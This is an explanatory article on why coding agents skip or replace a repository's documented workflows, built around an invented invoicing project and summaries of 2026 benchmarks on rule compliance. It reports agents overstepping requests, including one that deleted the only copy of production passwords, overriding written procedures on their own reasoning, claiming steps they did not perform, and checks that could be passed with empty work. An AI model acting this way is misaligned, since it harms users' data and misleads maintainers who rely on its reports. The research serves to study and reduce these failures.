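# Why language-model agents invent their own procedures instead of following a repository's documented workflows

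## Repository workflows and how a coding agent receives them

A software repository is a shared folder that holds a project's code and the history of every change to it. Most repositories also hold instructions for working on the code, such as which command runs the tests, what a bug fix must include, and how to publish a release. A documented workflow is a set of these instructions that gives the sequence of steps for a kind of task, either in prose or as a script. These workflows were written for people, but coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor now take on whole tasks in the same repositories. Process invention occurs when an agent finishes a task using its own steps even though a documented workflow exists for it. The first thing to check, before asking why a model would disregard a workflow, is whether the model received it.

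### How an agent chooses its next step

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as a command or an edit, reading the result, and then choosing the next action. The model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, offers it tools and runs its actions. *Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) defines context as the complete input to a single call of the model.

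Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any instructions that the user or project supplies, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and the harness then returns control to the user.

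The loop does not require a plan. Codex gives the model a tool for writing a task plan, but the plan is just more text in the context, and the model still chooses its actions as it goes. When choosing which steps to take and in what order, the model can draw on its training, what the harness put into the prompt, and the results of its own earlier actions. If the harness did not load a file and the model did not open it, a procedure in that file cannot affect the choice, however clearly it is written, unless the file was in the model's training data.

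Loading every file at the start would not work because each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (word fragments) for one call, including the model's own output. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin points out, and each adds text. Harnesses therefore limit what they load at the start, and whether that includes a written procedure depends on where the project keeps it.

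### Five places for the same four steps

Take an invented project, a small invoicing library by the name of Tally. Its maintainers want every bug fix to go through four steps:

- **A.** Write a test that fails because of the bug.
- **B.** Make the fix.
- **C.** Run the project's own test command, `make check`.
- **D.** Add a changelog entry as a new file in the folder `changes/`.

The maintainers could put these steps in a contributor guide, a context file, a skill, a script, or an automated check on submitted changes. Two surveys show how common each is. *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?* (Hora, Montandon and Costa, 2026) counted the files and folders in 10,000 repositories, drawn at random from active ones with at least 100 stars (bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,901 actively maintained projects in early November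 2026 for files that configure coding agents.

| Where the procedure sits | Share of repositories | When its text reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor guide (`CONTRIBUTING.md`) | 31.7% (Hora and colleagues) | Only if the model opens the file |
| Context file (`AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and similar) | 24.5% (Baltes and colleagues) | Automatically, at the start of a session |
| Skill | 7.9% (Baltes and colleagues) | Name and description automatically, the steps only once someone or something invokes the skill |
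| Script or build command | `scripts` folder 30.6%, `Makefile` 23.4% (Hora and colleagues) | Only if the model opens the file; running it returns just the output |
| Automated check on submitted changes | `workflows` folder 77.3% (Hora and colleagues) | Never, unless the model opens the file; the check runs regardless |

According to GitHub's *Setting guidelines for repository contributors*, the site displays a link to a repository's **contributor guide** whenever someone opens an issue or a pull request (a proposed change that awaits the maintainers' approval). An agent working at the command line in a copy of the repository doesn't get this link. It sees the guide only as a file name in a listing and has to take a separate action to open it. The home page of AGENTS.md, an open format for agent instructions, presents READMEs and contribution guidelines as material for humans, with a separate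 file for agents. If a project takes this division literally, the agent automatically gets only the instructions in the separate file.

**The context file** is the form that the harness does deliver, though under conditions that differ between tools. According to Zarzycki's *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to read `AGENTS.md` only on 18 September 2026. By default, it still reads that file only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` in the working folder or above it. In a census of 22,854 popular repositories, Zarzycki found 2,388 with both files. In most of these, one file points to the other, but 598 repositories keep separate content in each. In those 598, a default Claude Code session leaves out `AGENTS.md` unless `CLAUDE.md` imports it.

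Whether the model automatically receives a referenced file also depends on how the reference is written. An `@` before a file's path in `CLAUDE.md` makes the harness paste that file in. If the line just mentions the file in words, the model sees the contents only if it opens the file, as Anthropic's documentation explains for `AGENTS.md`. Suppose Tally's context file contained only the sentence "See CONTRIBUTING.md before you contribute." The model would receive that sentence in every session, but it would have to open `CONTRIBUTING.md` to see the four steps.

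An agent can receive a repository's instructions in full and still not follow them. Anthropic describes the contents of `CLAUDE.md` as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code inserts them as a user message after its own system prompt, with no guarantee that the model complies. Codex likewise gives user-supplied instructions the role "user", which Bolin ranks below "system" and "developer" in weight.

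Context files contain procedures as well as descriptions of the code. Zarzycki used language models to sort the statements in these files and found at least one rule about workflow in 85.4% of the repositories that have them. About half (49.7%) had a rule on verifying work before declaring it done, and 48.2% had one on writing tests. The topic figures are rough, since a human reviewer agreed with the models on the broad subject area in only 43–50% of the statements checked. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar picture from a slightly older sample of 332 Claude Code files, classified by hand. It found testing instructions in 75.0% of the files, a development process in 63.3% and build or run commands in 62.3%. One project in that study lists three commands to run before pushing a change (a formatter, a type checker and the tests), then the items that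 a pull request must contain. Tally's steps would fit in such a file, though they would be among many other instructions. The median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census is 818 words long, and 74.0% of the directives come without a reason.

A **skill** is a folder that contains a procedure and sometimes scripts and reference documents. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes how skills load in stages. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the prompt. The model reads a skill's full text only if it judges the skill relevant to the task, and reads further files only if it judges that it needs them for the task. A user can also call a skill directly with a typed command. Otherwise, an agent in Tally would see a line such as "bugfix: steps for fixing a bug" and would have to choose to open the skill to read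 the steps.

Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) recommends keeping `CLAUDE.md` under 200 lines and moving any 30-line procedure into a skill, because every line in `CLAUDE.md` takes up room in every session and dilutes the rest. This makes sense for saving space, but it moves the text most like a documented workflow from a file the model receives automatically to one it receives only if it decides to load it.

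Projects seem to be following the advice. In February 2026, Galster and colleagues found skills in 158 of the 2,853 repositories that had any agent configuration, or 5.5%. By November, Baltes and colleagues found them in 3,218 of 10,944, or 29.4%. Agent configuration as a whole also spread, from 4,738 of 36,710 projects (about 13%) in the same research group's earlier dataset, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), to 27% in November. The samples and detection rules changed, which may explain some of the growth but is unlikely to account for a fivefold rise in the share with skills.

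**The script or build command** stores steps that a computer can run. `make check` runs Tally's tests in the right order with the right settings even if no one has read the `Makefile`, and only the output enters the context. Anthropic cites this as an advantage of putting scripts inside skills, since code gives the same result each time and need not take up context. Few projects had used this option by February. Of the 601 skills that Galster and colleagues examined, 85.5% contained no scripts or other additional resources. A script also helps only if the agent knows about it. If no loaded text mentions `make check`, the model has to find the command in a listing or guess that it exists.

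**The automated check** works even if the agent doesn't know about it. When someone submits a change to Tally, GitHub can run the test suite and look for a new file in `changes/`. In the sample of Hora and colleagues, only 0.2% of the repositories that already existed in 2016 had a `workflows` folder that year, and now more than three quarters of the repositories have one. However, a check covers only what someone has turned into code. Testing for a changelog file is easy, but it is much harder to tell from the finished change whether step A came before step B. The result also comes late, perhaps after the agent has sent its final message.

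Hooks apply the same idea within the session. A hook is a command that the harness runs at a fixed moment, such as after every file edit. According to Anthropic, a hook's configuration stays outside the context, but if the hook blocks an action, the error is added to the context so the model can use it. Baltes and colleagues found hooks in only 498 projects, 1.2% of their sample.

### A correct fix by other steps

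Suppose Tally keeps its four steps in `CONTRIBUTING.md` and has no context file, skill, hook or automated check. A user asks an agent to fix a crash caused by invoices with a 100% discount. The trajectory, the full record of the agent's actions and their results, might run as follows.

1. The agent lists the top folder. The output includes `CONTRIBUTING.md`, `Makefile`, `changes/`, `src/` and `tests/`.
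2. It searches the source code for "discount" and finds a function that divides by the discounted total.
3. It opens that file and edits the function to handle a total of zero.
4. It writes a short script, `try_discount.py`, which calls the function with discounts of 0, 50 and 100% and prints the results. All three are right.
5. It deletes the script and reports that it has fixed and tested the bug.

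The fix is correct and the agent tested it, but of the four prescribed steps it carried out only B. It replaced A and C with its own script and did not do D.

Every part of the loop worked. At each step, the model chose a reasonable next action from what was in its context: the request, some code, some command output and a list of file names. One command would have shown it the four steps, but they never entered the context. If the project had put them in a context file, the model would have had them from its first action, and the same trajectory would need a different explanation. If the project had an automated check for a changelog file, the agent could have worked the same way and the submission would have failed.

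### Why working code is not enough for the maintainers

Tally's maintainers now have a pull request with a good one-line change, but someone still has to notice that the test is missing, write it or ask for it, run `make check`, and add the changelog entry. Each chore is small, but contributor guides exist largely to prevent such work. An older edition of GitHub's *Setting guidelines for repository contributors* justifies the guide by the time people lose when maintainers have to reject badly made pull requests and contributors have to resubmit them. Agents add to this work. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) summarises earlier studies of real projects and reports that maintainers often merge agents' pull requests but still have to make fixes, frequently to meet the project's own standards. The summary does not separate skipped steps from other breaches,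 such as those of coding style, so it does not show how much of this work comes from agents inventing their own procedures.

The value of predictability is harder to measure. Citing research on human-machine teams, Ghimire and Damian say that people work well with an agent whose next moves they can foresee and, where necessary, correct. If every fix to Tally follows the four steps, a reviewer knows where to look: the new test shows what the bug was, and the file in `changes/` describes the effect on users. An agent that works out its own procedure may test with a throwaway script in one session and by hand in the next, since it starts each session without memory of the project. The reviewer then has to work out what the agent did before judging whether it was enough.

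The agent's procedure also left an incomplete record of the change. In Zarzycki's census, 27.2% of context files with rules on pull-request descriptions require a test plan or evidence of verification, making it the most common requirement. Tally's agent did verify its work, but the script is gone, so the only evidence left is the agent's own statement. The changelog has no entry for the discount crash, so it won't show which release fixed it. `make check` won't catch the crash if a later edit brings it back.

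## What counts as an invented process and how it is measured

The discount fix in Tally counts as process invention because it meets four conditions:

1. The project has a documented workflow for this kind of task.
2. The workflow applies to the task at hand.
3. The agent could have reached it, in this case by opening `CONTRIBUTING.md`.
4. The agent did the work by steps of its own devising instead.

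Researchers have no settled name for process invention. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "plan violations" for an agent's departures from the plan in its instructions. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) measures "policy compliance", or whether an agent follows the rules in a repository's documentation. Both terms are broader than process invention. For example, an agent that writes a 90-character change summary where the project allows 70 has broken a policy but hasn't followed a different procedure.

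It can be hard to decide whether a workflow applies. For *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, a language-model agent extracted 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of twelve repositories and turned each into a small checking program. A program can return "not applicable" if nothing in the run being checked triggered its rule. For example, if someone asks an agent to correct a typo in Tally's README, a failing test makes no sense, so its absence shouldn't count as a violation. A request may also call for only part of a workflow. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case based on a video game's guide to playing a doctor. In the guide, the doctor gives the patient a suitable food after certain lab tests, but the user asks only for a diagnosis, so the agent should run the tests and stop.

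A workflow can be more or less within an agent's reach. One that is already in the context is plainly within reach, and so is one in a file that the agent could open with a single command. A page on a company wiki that the agent can't access is out of reach. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made language models the copilot of a simulated light aircraft and graded their handling of emergencies against the aircraft's official handbook. By design, the models had neither the text of the emergency procedures nor a tool for looking it up, so they worked from memory. A model that departed from the handbook may not have known the procedure.

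### Behaviour that is easy to confuse with it

An agent can handle Tally's workflow badly without inventing one of its own.

| Behaviour | Example in Tally | Why it is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a step | The agent does A, B and C but writes no changelog entry | It followed the workflow as far as it went and put nothing in D's place |
| Changing the order | It makes the fix, then writes the test | Every prescribed step is there |
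| Failing at a step | It runs `make check`, which crashes on a missing package, and reports this | It attempted the prescribed step |
| Filling a gap | It picks a name for the changelog file because the guide has no naming rule | The project prescribed nothing on this point |
| Doing more than asked | It completes all four steps, then reformats every file in `src/` | It followed the workflow but exceeded the request |

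The discount fix differs from all of these because the agent replaced A and C with its own script. The agent only skipped D. Real trajectories often mix replacement and skipping.

Some of these failures easily turn into process invention. If `make check` crashes and the agent tries the changed function by hand and declares the bug fixed, it has replaced step C. Changing the order of steps can also invalidate a step. Step A requires a test that fails because of the bug, but a test the agent writes after the fix has never failed, unless the agent temporarily removes the fix to run it.

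### Gaps in the instructions and limits on the request

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for gap-filling. It covers 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a test release, each with one intended safe action. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, with everything else unchanged. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they name its target, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared one.

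Five combinations of agent and model then worked through the tasks with confirmation prompts switched off. Depending on the combination, the agent touched the wrong object or went further than necessary in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which it acted at all. How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the instruction identified it exactly, 67.9% of the runs with an action were entirely right, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The agents usually chose a plausible object from what they could see and went ahead. The harness affected how often they asked instead. The same model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode.

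These agents had no written rule to consult, so their guesses weren't process invention. But if Tally's contributor guide had defined a stale branch as one that is merged and has been idle for 90 days, an agent that guessed without opening the guide would have been inventing a procedure. The agent's behavior would be the same in both cases, so identifying process invention requires checking the project's documentation as well as the trajectory.

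Whether an agent has done more than asked depends on what the user permitted. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder with a user's login keys. In one of the paper's scenarios, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, two of which are junk. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five, including the only copy of the production passwords. A later benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across twenty combinations of agent and model.

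An agent can invent a workflow without being overeager, and vice versa. Tally's agent invented one without touching anything it shouldn't have. Nobody had asked for its temporary script, but the script would probably count as "necessary collateral" in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which separates that category from "scope expansion". Under the same audit, an agent has more latitude when the request is vague ("fix the build") than when it is precise ("fix this test").

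Qu and colleagues also ran into a measurement problem that applies to process invention. They gave Claude Code 76 scenarios in two versions, with and without a paragraph on what the user had consented to. Overeager actions occurred in 0.0% of GLM-4.6 runs and 3.9% of Sonnet 4.6 runs with the paragraph, and in 17.1% and 15.8% without it. The size of the effect is uncertain, since for GLM-4.6 it shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the full set of 500 scenarios, where other features varied too. Still, an agent that has just read the limits doesn't need to infer them. Similarly, pasting a workflow into the prompt tests whether the agent follows it, but not whether it would have found it. Liu and colleagues and Anand and colleagues both supply the procedure, so their results concern agents that already have it.

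### Deviating for a reason, or never considering the step

The four conditions don't depend on what the agent was thinking. An agent can meet them whether it reads Tally's guide and decides against a changelog entry or never opens the guide. The difference matters a lot to anyone trying to fix the problem, and the cockpit study has the most useful labels for it.

Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models three times on each of 73 emergency tasks. They read all 557 failed runs of four models whose reasoning text they could see, and gave each run one or more of six labels. In a **reasoned deviation**, which occurred in 39.1% of these failed runs, the model states a reason and acts on it against the handbook. For example, the handbook requires the crew to switch off the standby battery during an electrical fire. One model reasoned that the battery should stay armed "for normal operation" and left it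 on, and the fire kept burning.

A **missing critical step** is one that the model neither carries out nor mentions in any of its runs on that type of emergency. Of all the labels, this one comes closest to identifying steps the model never considered. The most common label, at 54.4%, was **inconsistent execution**, which mostly means that the model left out a step it carried out in another run on the same type of emergency, with no visible reason for the change. **Execution drift** covers cases where the model lists a step and then silently drops it, or claims to have done something it didn't do.

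In Tally, skipping the changelog entry because the agent decides a one-line fix doesn't need one would be a reasoned deviation. If the agent writes the entry on Monday and forgets it on Tuesday, that is inconsistent execution, but you couldn't tell from Tuesday's trajectory alone. Yuan and colleagues checked for this inconsistency across repeated attempts at the same task. When a model omitted a step in a failed run, it carried out that step in at least one of its other two attempts 44.4% to 89.2% of the time, depending on the model. An omission in a single trajectory is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know the step.

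The models' reasons were often sensible in general but wrong for the aircraft. All four models opened the cabin vents to clear smoke while the fire warning was still on, although the handbook tells the crew to wait until the fire is out. Stronger models didn't make this kind of mistake much less often. Each of the four had between 117 and 164 failures (unmet goals or safety violations) with a visible reason. Failures with no visible reason fell from 526 for the weakest model to 109 and 114 for the two strongest. If that pattern holds elsewhere, better models will forget fewer steps but will keep overriding them. But four models are a small sample, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that led to an action.

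### Scoring a trajectory against a plan

Liu and colleagues measure adherence with three fractions and their average. Their agents fix bugs under a plan with four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. Fixed rules assign each action to a phase. For example, creating a new test counts as reproduction before the agent first edits the application's code and as validation afterward. This turns the trajectory into a string of letters, which a program compares with the plan.

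- **Phase coverage** = prescribed phases that occur at least once ÷ all prescribed phases.
- **Phase order** = the largest number of phases whose first occurrences are in the prescribed order ÷ all prescribed phases.
- **Phase fidelity** = all prescribed phases ÷ all distinct phases in the plan and the trajectory together.
- **Plan compliance** = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity), the geometric mean of the three.

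The geometric mean multiplies the fractions, so a high value in one can't fully make up for a low value in another. If an agent does none of the prescribed steps, coverage is zero, which makes the overall score zero.

Suppose an agent in Tally writes the failing test (A), runs `make check` (C), makes the fix (B), and then tests the fix with a script of its own (X). It never writes the changelog entry.

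Coverage is 3/4, because A, B and C occur and D doesn't. Taken in the plan's order, the steps A, B and C first occur at positions 1, 3 and 2. The longest rising sequence in that list has two members (1, 3 or 1, 2), so order is 2/4. Fidelity is 4/5, because the plan has four kinds of step and the trajectory adds one more, X. The overall score is ∛(0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8) = ∛0.3, or about 0.67.

Other trajectories make the number easier to interpret:

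| Trajectory | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, X | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/5 | 0.93 |
| A, C, B, D | 4/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0.91 |
| A, B, C | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 0.83 |
| A, C, B, X | 3/4 | 2/4 | 4/5 | 0.67 |
| B, X (the discount fix) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4/5 | 0.37 |

Leaving out a step lowers the scores more than misplacing one, because it reduces both coverage and order. An extra step lowers them only a little, and repeating it has no further effect, because fidelity counts each kind of step once. An agent that runs fifty home-made scripts therefore gets the same fidelity as an agent that runs one. The result also depends on which actions the scorer labels. The table leaves out the searching and reading that came before the discount fix. If those actions had their own letter, the fix's fidelity would fall to 4/6.

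A more serious weakness is that the score can penalise a good alternative. Suppose `make check` only runs the test program `pytest` with certain settings, and the agent runs `pytest` directly with the same settings. A scorer that looks for the words `make check` will record a missing step and an extra one, even though the same tests ran. In the original study, the formula similarly lowered the fidelity scores of two of the four models for running the repository's existing tests, a practice that Liu and colleagues themselves call useful.

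The opposite error is to credit the agent for a step it did not really carry out. A new test that passes on the buggy code does not reproduce the bug, but the labelling rules still count it as reproduction. An agent could likewise run `make check`, ignore the failures, create an empty file in `changes/`, and get full marks for C and D. When Liu and colleagues validated their labels, two of them sorted 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the program. The program therefore probably recognises tests correctly, but the agreement does not show whether the tests were any good.

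The score also doesn't weigh steps by importance, so dropping the changelog entry lowers coverage as much as dropping the fix. A correct final result can't replace the score, because agents can reach one without running the procedure at all. But a low score doesn't prove the work was bad, and Liu and colleagues advise against training agents simply to maximise it.

### Turning a manual into automatic checks

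A four-phase plan is easy to encode as letters. Company manuals are harder to encode because they run to many pages and most of their steps depend on conditions. Anand and colleagues generate checks from such manuals automatically. In their manual for hardware purchases, the agent must assign a warehouse worker to fetch an item if it is in stock, and may place an order only if it is out of stock.

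1. A program splits the manual into passages, a language model marks which ones refer to each other, and the program picks a related group.
2. A language model writes a concrete task from the group, such as a request for a particular monitor that is in stock.
3. A language model writes the checks for that task. A check can require a tool call, forbid one, or fix the order of two calls. For the monitor, one check forbids `create_purchase_order`.
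4. In a separate pass, a language model turns the same passages into a set of rules about what must be true before each tool can run and what the tool then changes.
5. A solver, a program that searches for logical conflicts, looks for a sequence of up to 16 calls that passes every check but breaks the rules. It also looks for sequences that obey the rules but fail a single check.
6. A language model judges which side is wrong and proposes a repair, for up to five rounds. Cases that still conflict go to a human or are dropped.

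The solver can only detect places where two independent readings of the manual disagree, so it would miss a mistake that both readings share. Anand and colleagues inspected the surviving tasks by hand and found no such mistakes. Of the 703 generated tasks, 285 made it into the final benchmark.

These checks handle alternative routes better than a fixed sequence does, since an agent may take any path that makes the required calls and avoids the forbidden ones. For Tally, the checks might require a run of `make check`, a new file in `changes/`, and a new test before the first edit in `src/`. Coding agents are harder to check this way than the purchasing agent, which has a separate tool for each operation. A coding agent can do almost everything through the command line and can write the same operation in many ways.

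Six models attempted each of the 285 tasks five times, with the manual available, and failed 10,895 checks in total. In 58% of these failures, the agent never made a required call. In another 18%, an ordering rule failed because the call it depended on never happened. Forbidden calls made up 20%, and calls in the wrong order only 2%. The last figure is low partly because a skipped step can't also be counted as out of order.

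Most of the missing calls were lookups that the manual required before a change, such as checking the inventory or reading the details of an order. In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order that is no longer open to changes. In all five attempts, the strongest model tested made six lookups, found that the order was closed to changes, and left it alone. Two smaller models read the order and immediately tried to modify it, also in all five attempts. By the definition above, this is mostly skipping, because the agents put nothing in place of the lookups. The models tested were small or mid-sized, among them GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents.

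Hand inspection also found checks that rejected valid work. One required the agent to give a diabetic patient cookies because the pipeline had sampled one page of the guide without another page that listed other suitable foods. Others required the exact wording of an address, so "United Kingdom" would fail where the check had "UK". Anand and colleagues corrected or removed these checks, but they could not write a workable one for an airline manual's rule that passengers should not learn of a bomb threat. Forbidding all announcements would be too strict, and forbidding one particular sentence would not work because the agent could phrase the same news differently.

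## Failing to find the written procedure

In the discount fix, Tally's agent saw `CONTRIBUTING.md` in a folder listing but never opened it. Two benchmarks from 2026 suggest that agents normally behave this way. Both also tested what happens when agents receive the rules, and the improvement was smaller than one might expect.

### How rarely agents look

The larger benchmark is SWE-CC, which uses the 823 rules from *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*. Its tasks are 500 real bugs from the twelve projects, all Python software, including Django, matplotlib and SymPy. The bugs come from SWE-bench Verified, an established set of bug reports with tests that show whether a fix works. SWE-bench tests only the code, but in SWE-CC the agent must also make a commit (a recorded set of changes with a message) and write a pull-request description, and it may edit tests and documentation. Four models attempted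 every task in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, under two conditions, for a total of 8,000 runs.

In the first condition, the prompt contains the web address of the project's contribution guidelines and a bold instruction to fetch and read them before starting any work. In the second, the rules are in a local file, and the prompt contains a similar instruction to read it. Even the first condition gives the agent more help than it would usually get, since few users who ask for a bug fix will add a link to the guidelines.

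Agents given the link tried to fetch a guideline page in only 28.9% of runs and retrieved any rules in 12.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of its OpenHands runs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in 3.6% of its runs in either harness. More than half of all attempts retrieved no rules because the harness cut off long output or the agent mishandled the page, for example by failing to process unusual characters. An agent can therefore follow the prompt and still start work without the rules.

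When the rules were in a local file, agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and nearly all of its text then entered their context. By default, mini-SWE-agent shortens any output above 10,000 characters, but the researchers exempted the rules file because it would otherwise have lost its middle. Under the default setting, a project's contributor guide would be shortened if it exceeded that limit.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents 106 issues from 49 repositories that have rules for AI-assisted contributions. When nobody mentioned the guidelines, the agents opened the file with the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%), excluding cases where the harness loaded the rule automatically. The agents had not opened the file in 242 of the 248 violations that occurred in these unaided runs. This doesn't show that reading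 the file would have prevented the violations, because the agents almost never opened it in compliant runs either.

### What reading the rules changes

SWE-CC's compliance rate is the share of applicable rules that the agent satisfied, excluding rules the checker couldn't decide. When agents had only the link, the rate averaged 55.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 58.2% in OpenHands. With the local file, it rose by about 9 percentage points in each, to 64.4% and 67.0%. The agents fixed about as many bugs with the file as with only the link.

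The violation rate fell from 44.3% to 35.6% in one harness and from 41.8% to 33.0% in the other, so better delivery cut it by about a fifth. The number of violations per successful run fell by less, from 7.7 to 6.6, partly because agents with the file did more of the things the rules cover, such as writing release notes.

The one-fifth drop in violations somewhat understates the effect of reading the rules, since a few agents with the link did read them and a few with the file did not. Gemini 3.7 Flash offers the cleanest comparison because it retrieved rules in at most 1.0% of its runs with the link and opened the file in at least 98.6% of its runs with the file. Its violation rate was about a quarter lower with the file in both harnesses. With the link, it still satisfied 54–56% of the applicable rules despite having read almost none of them, so a compliance rate above half doesn't show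 that an agent has read the rules.

The checkers add some uncertainty. Of the 823, 529 are approximate, meaning they test for a visible sign of what the rule requires. For example, Django's commit summaries should be in the past tense, so the checker looks for a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. Based on two software engineers' review of 150 checkers, the researchers estimate that 87% encode their rules correctly. The most common dispute was over checkers that applied a rule too widely. On the 294 exact checkers alone, the average gain from the local file rises to 12–13 points, a 26–30% reduction in violations.

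*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check. It describes a system that collects a repository's rules in advance and gives the agent a folder of them, arranged by the part of the code to which they apply. Three models added features to six Python projects in 121 tasks. One of the projects, Jinja, requires an entry in `CHANGES.rst` for every code change, much like Tally's step D. Without the folder, one agent wrote a new feature for Jinja with tests and documentation and passed all 171 functional checks, but did not update the changelog.

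Compliance with rules on contributions, such as tests, documentation and changelogs, was 25–34% without the folder, depending on the model, and 33–49% with it, which eliminated 11–23% of the violations. The agents could choose what to read in the folder, so they may not have seen the full text. Generated documentation that explained how the code works made little difference to compliance with these rules and lowered it for one model. Compliance with rules about how the software should behave was already 88–96% without any added guidance, probably because an agent satisfies many of them just by making the feature work.

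Together, the two studies suggest that better delivery removes roughly 10% to 30% of violations. One possible reason for the low figure is the number of rules, since matplotlib alone has 167 mandatory rules in SWE-CC. But *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents got only the design constraints relevant to their issue and then revised their own patches. Violation rates fell for every model but remained high.

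The models in SWE-CC and in the study by He and colleagues are all much weaker than the strongest now available, and most are versions built to be small and cheap. A stronger model might fetch the guidelines more often or use them better, but we can't tell from these experiments how large any improvement would be.

### Rules that match training and rules that are local

The local file helped far more with some kinds of rule than with others. These are the average compliance rates in OpenHands. The pattern in mini-SWE-agent is much the same.

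| Kind of rule | Example | With the link | With the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | Don't raise the bare `Exception` class | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Tests | Name test files `test_*.py` or `*_test.py` | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commit conventions | Write the summary in the past tense and end it with a period | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation | Give every public function a docstring | 62.2% | 62.6% |
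| Code quality | Pass the project's formatters and linters | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| Pull-request and release details | Add a changelog file | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | Disclose the AI tools used and their purpose | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents mostly satisfied the style rules without reading them, so reading them would have changed little. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* attributes this to training, in which models have seen so much idiomatic Python that they write it by default. Agents may also copy the style of the surrounding files, and the data can't separate the two effects.

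Commit conventions conflict between projects. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask prohibits one. Django's messages also use the past tense and end with a period, contrary to most projects' conventions. Only 12 of the 823 rules have a close counterpart in another of the twelve projects, so a habit that suits one project may break the rules of the next. But an agent that has read a commit rule can comply by changing a single line. By a rough calculation from the published rates and counts, commit rules made up a tenth of the violations with the link but almost half of the overall reduction.

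Tally's changelog entry is in the same category as the pull-request and release details. Reading the file helps with these rules too, but agents that had it still broke about four in ten of those that applied.

The rules for AI-assisted contributions had the lowest compliance, and by the same calculation they account for about 40% of all violations in both conditions. This is partly because eighteen of the benchmark's checks, most of them in this group, concern a human contributor. For example, some require a person to certify that they have read and understood the change. No agent can truthfully pass these checks on its own. Without this group of rules, average compliance rises to about 67% with the link and 75% with the file. But agents could have followed the disclosure rules, and they often failed to even with the rules in context. OpenHands' standard system prompt already contains an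 instruction to disclose AI authorship in pull requests.

Training is unlikely to teach a model what to disclose, because the rules are too new and vary too much. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, tracked 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 of them created in 2026. In a broader set of 281 policies, 48.8% require disclosure and 4.6% say that contributors needn't disclose. Some projects want a line in the commit message that credits the AI tool, while others forbid the co-author line that some agents add by default. Among the 2,000 most popular repositories, the researchers found AI policies in 228 contributor guides but only 34 agent configuration files. The second number is probably too low, since they searched those files only for the word "policy". Still, many projects seem to keep their rules for agents in contributor guides, which agents rarely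 open.

Disclosure of AI use is also uncommon. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, looked at eight established scientific Python projects whose pull-request templates all ask about AI use. In the median project, 4.56% of pull requests from January to September 2026 disclosed it. Nobody knows how many of the other pull requests used AI, so this figure isn't a compliance rate.

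In SWE-CC's successful runs, 50.3% of violations were in the agent's conduct, such as failing to run the test suite before committing. A reviewer who saw only the final code would miss them. The benchmark also counts violations of disclosure rules in this group, because a checker needs to know how the agent worked to decide whether it should have disclosed anything.

SWE-CC also provides little evidence about long procedures. All 500 tasks are bug fixes, 231 of them in Django, and 304 of the 823 rules never applied in any run. SymPy, for example, has a documented workflow for retiring an old function. The contributor has to record the version, write a warning with migration advice, add a test and a documentation entry, and flag the change in the release notes. Fixing a bug doesn't call for any of this workflow. The checkers also couldn't have measured compliance with Tally's step A, because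 the saved runs don't record whether a new test failed before the fix.

### Not finding a rule and not obeying it

Breaking a rule the agent never saw is a different problem from breaking one in its context. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues reran their tasks with the relevant rule copied word for word into `AGENTS.md`, which they made sure each harness would load. Each cell below gives the number of compliant runs out of all valid runs.

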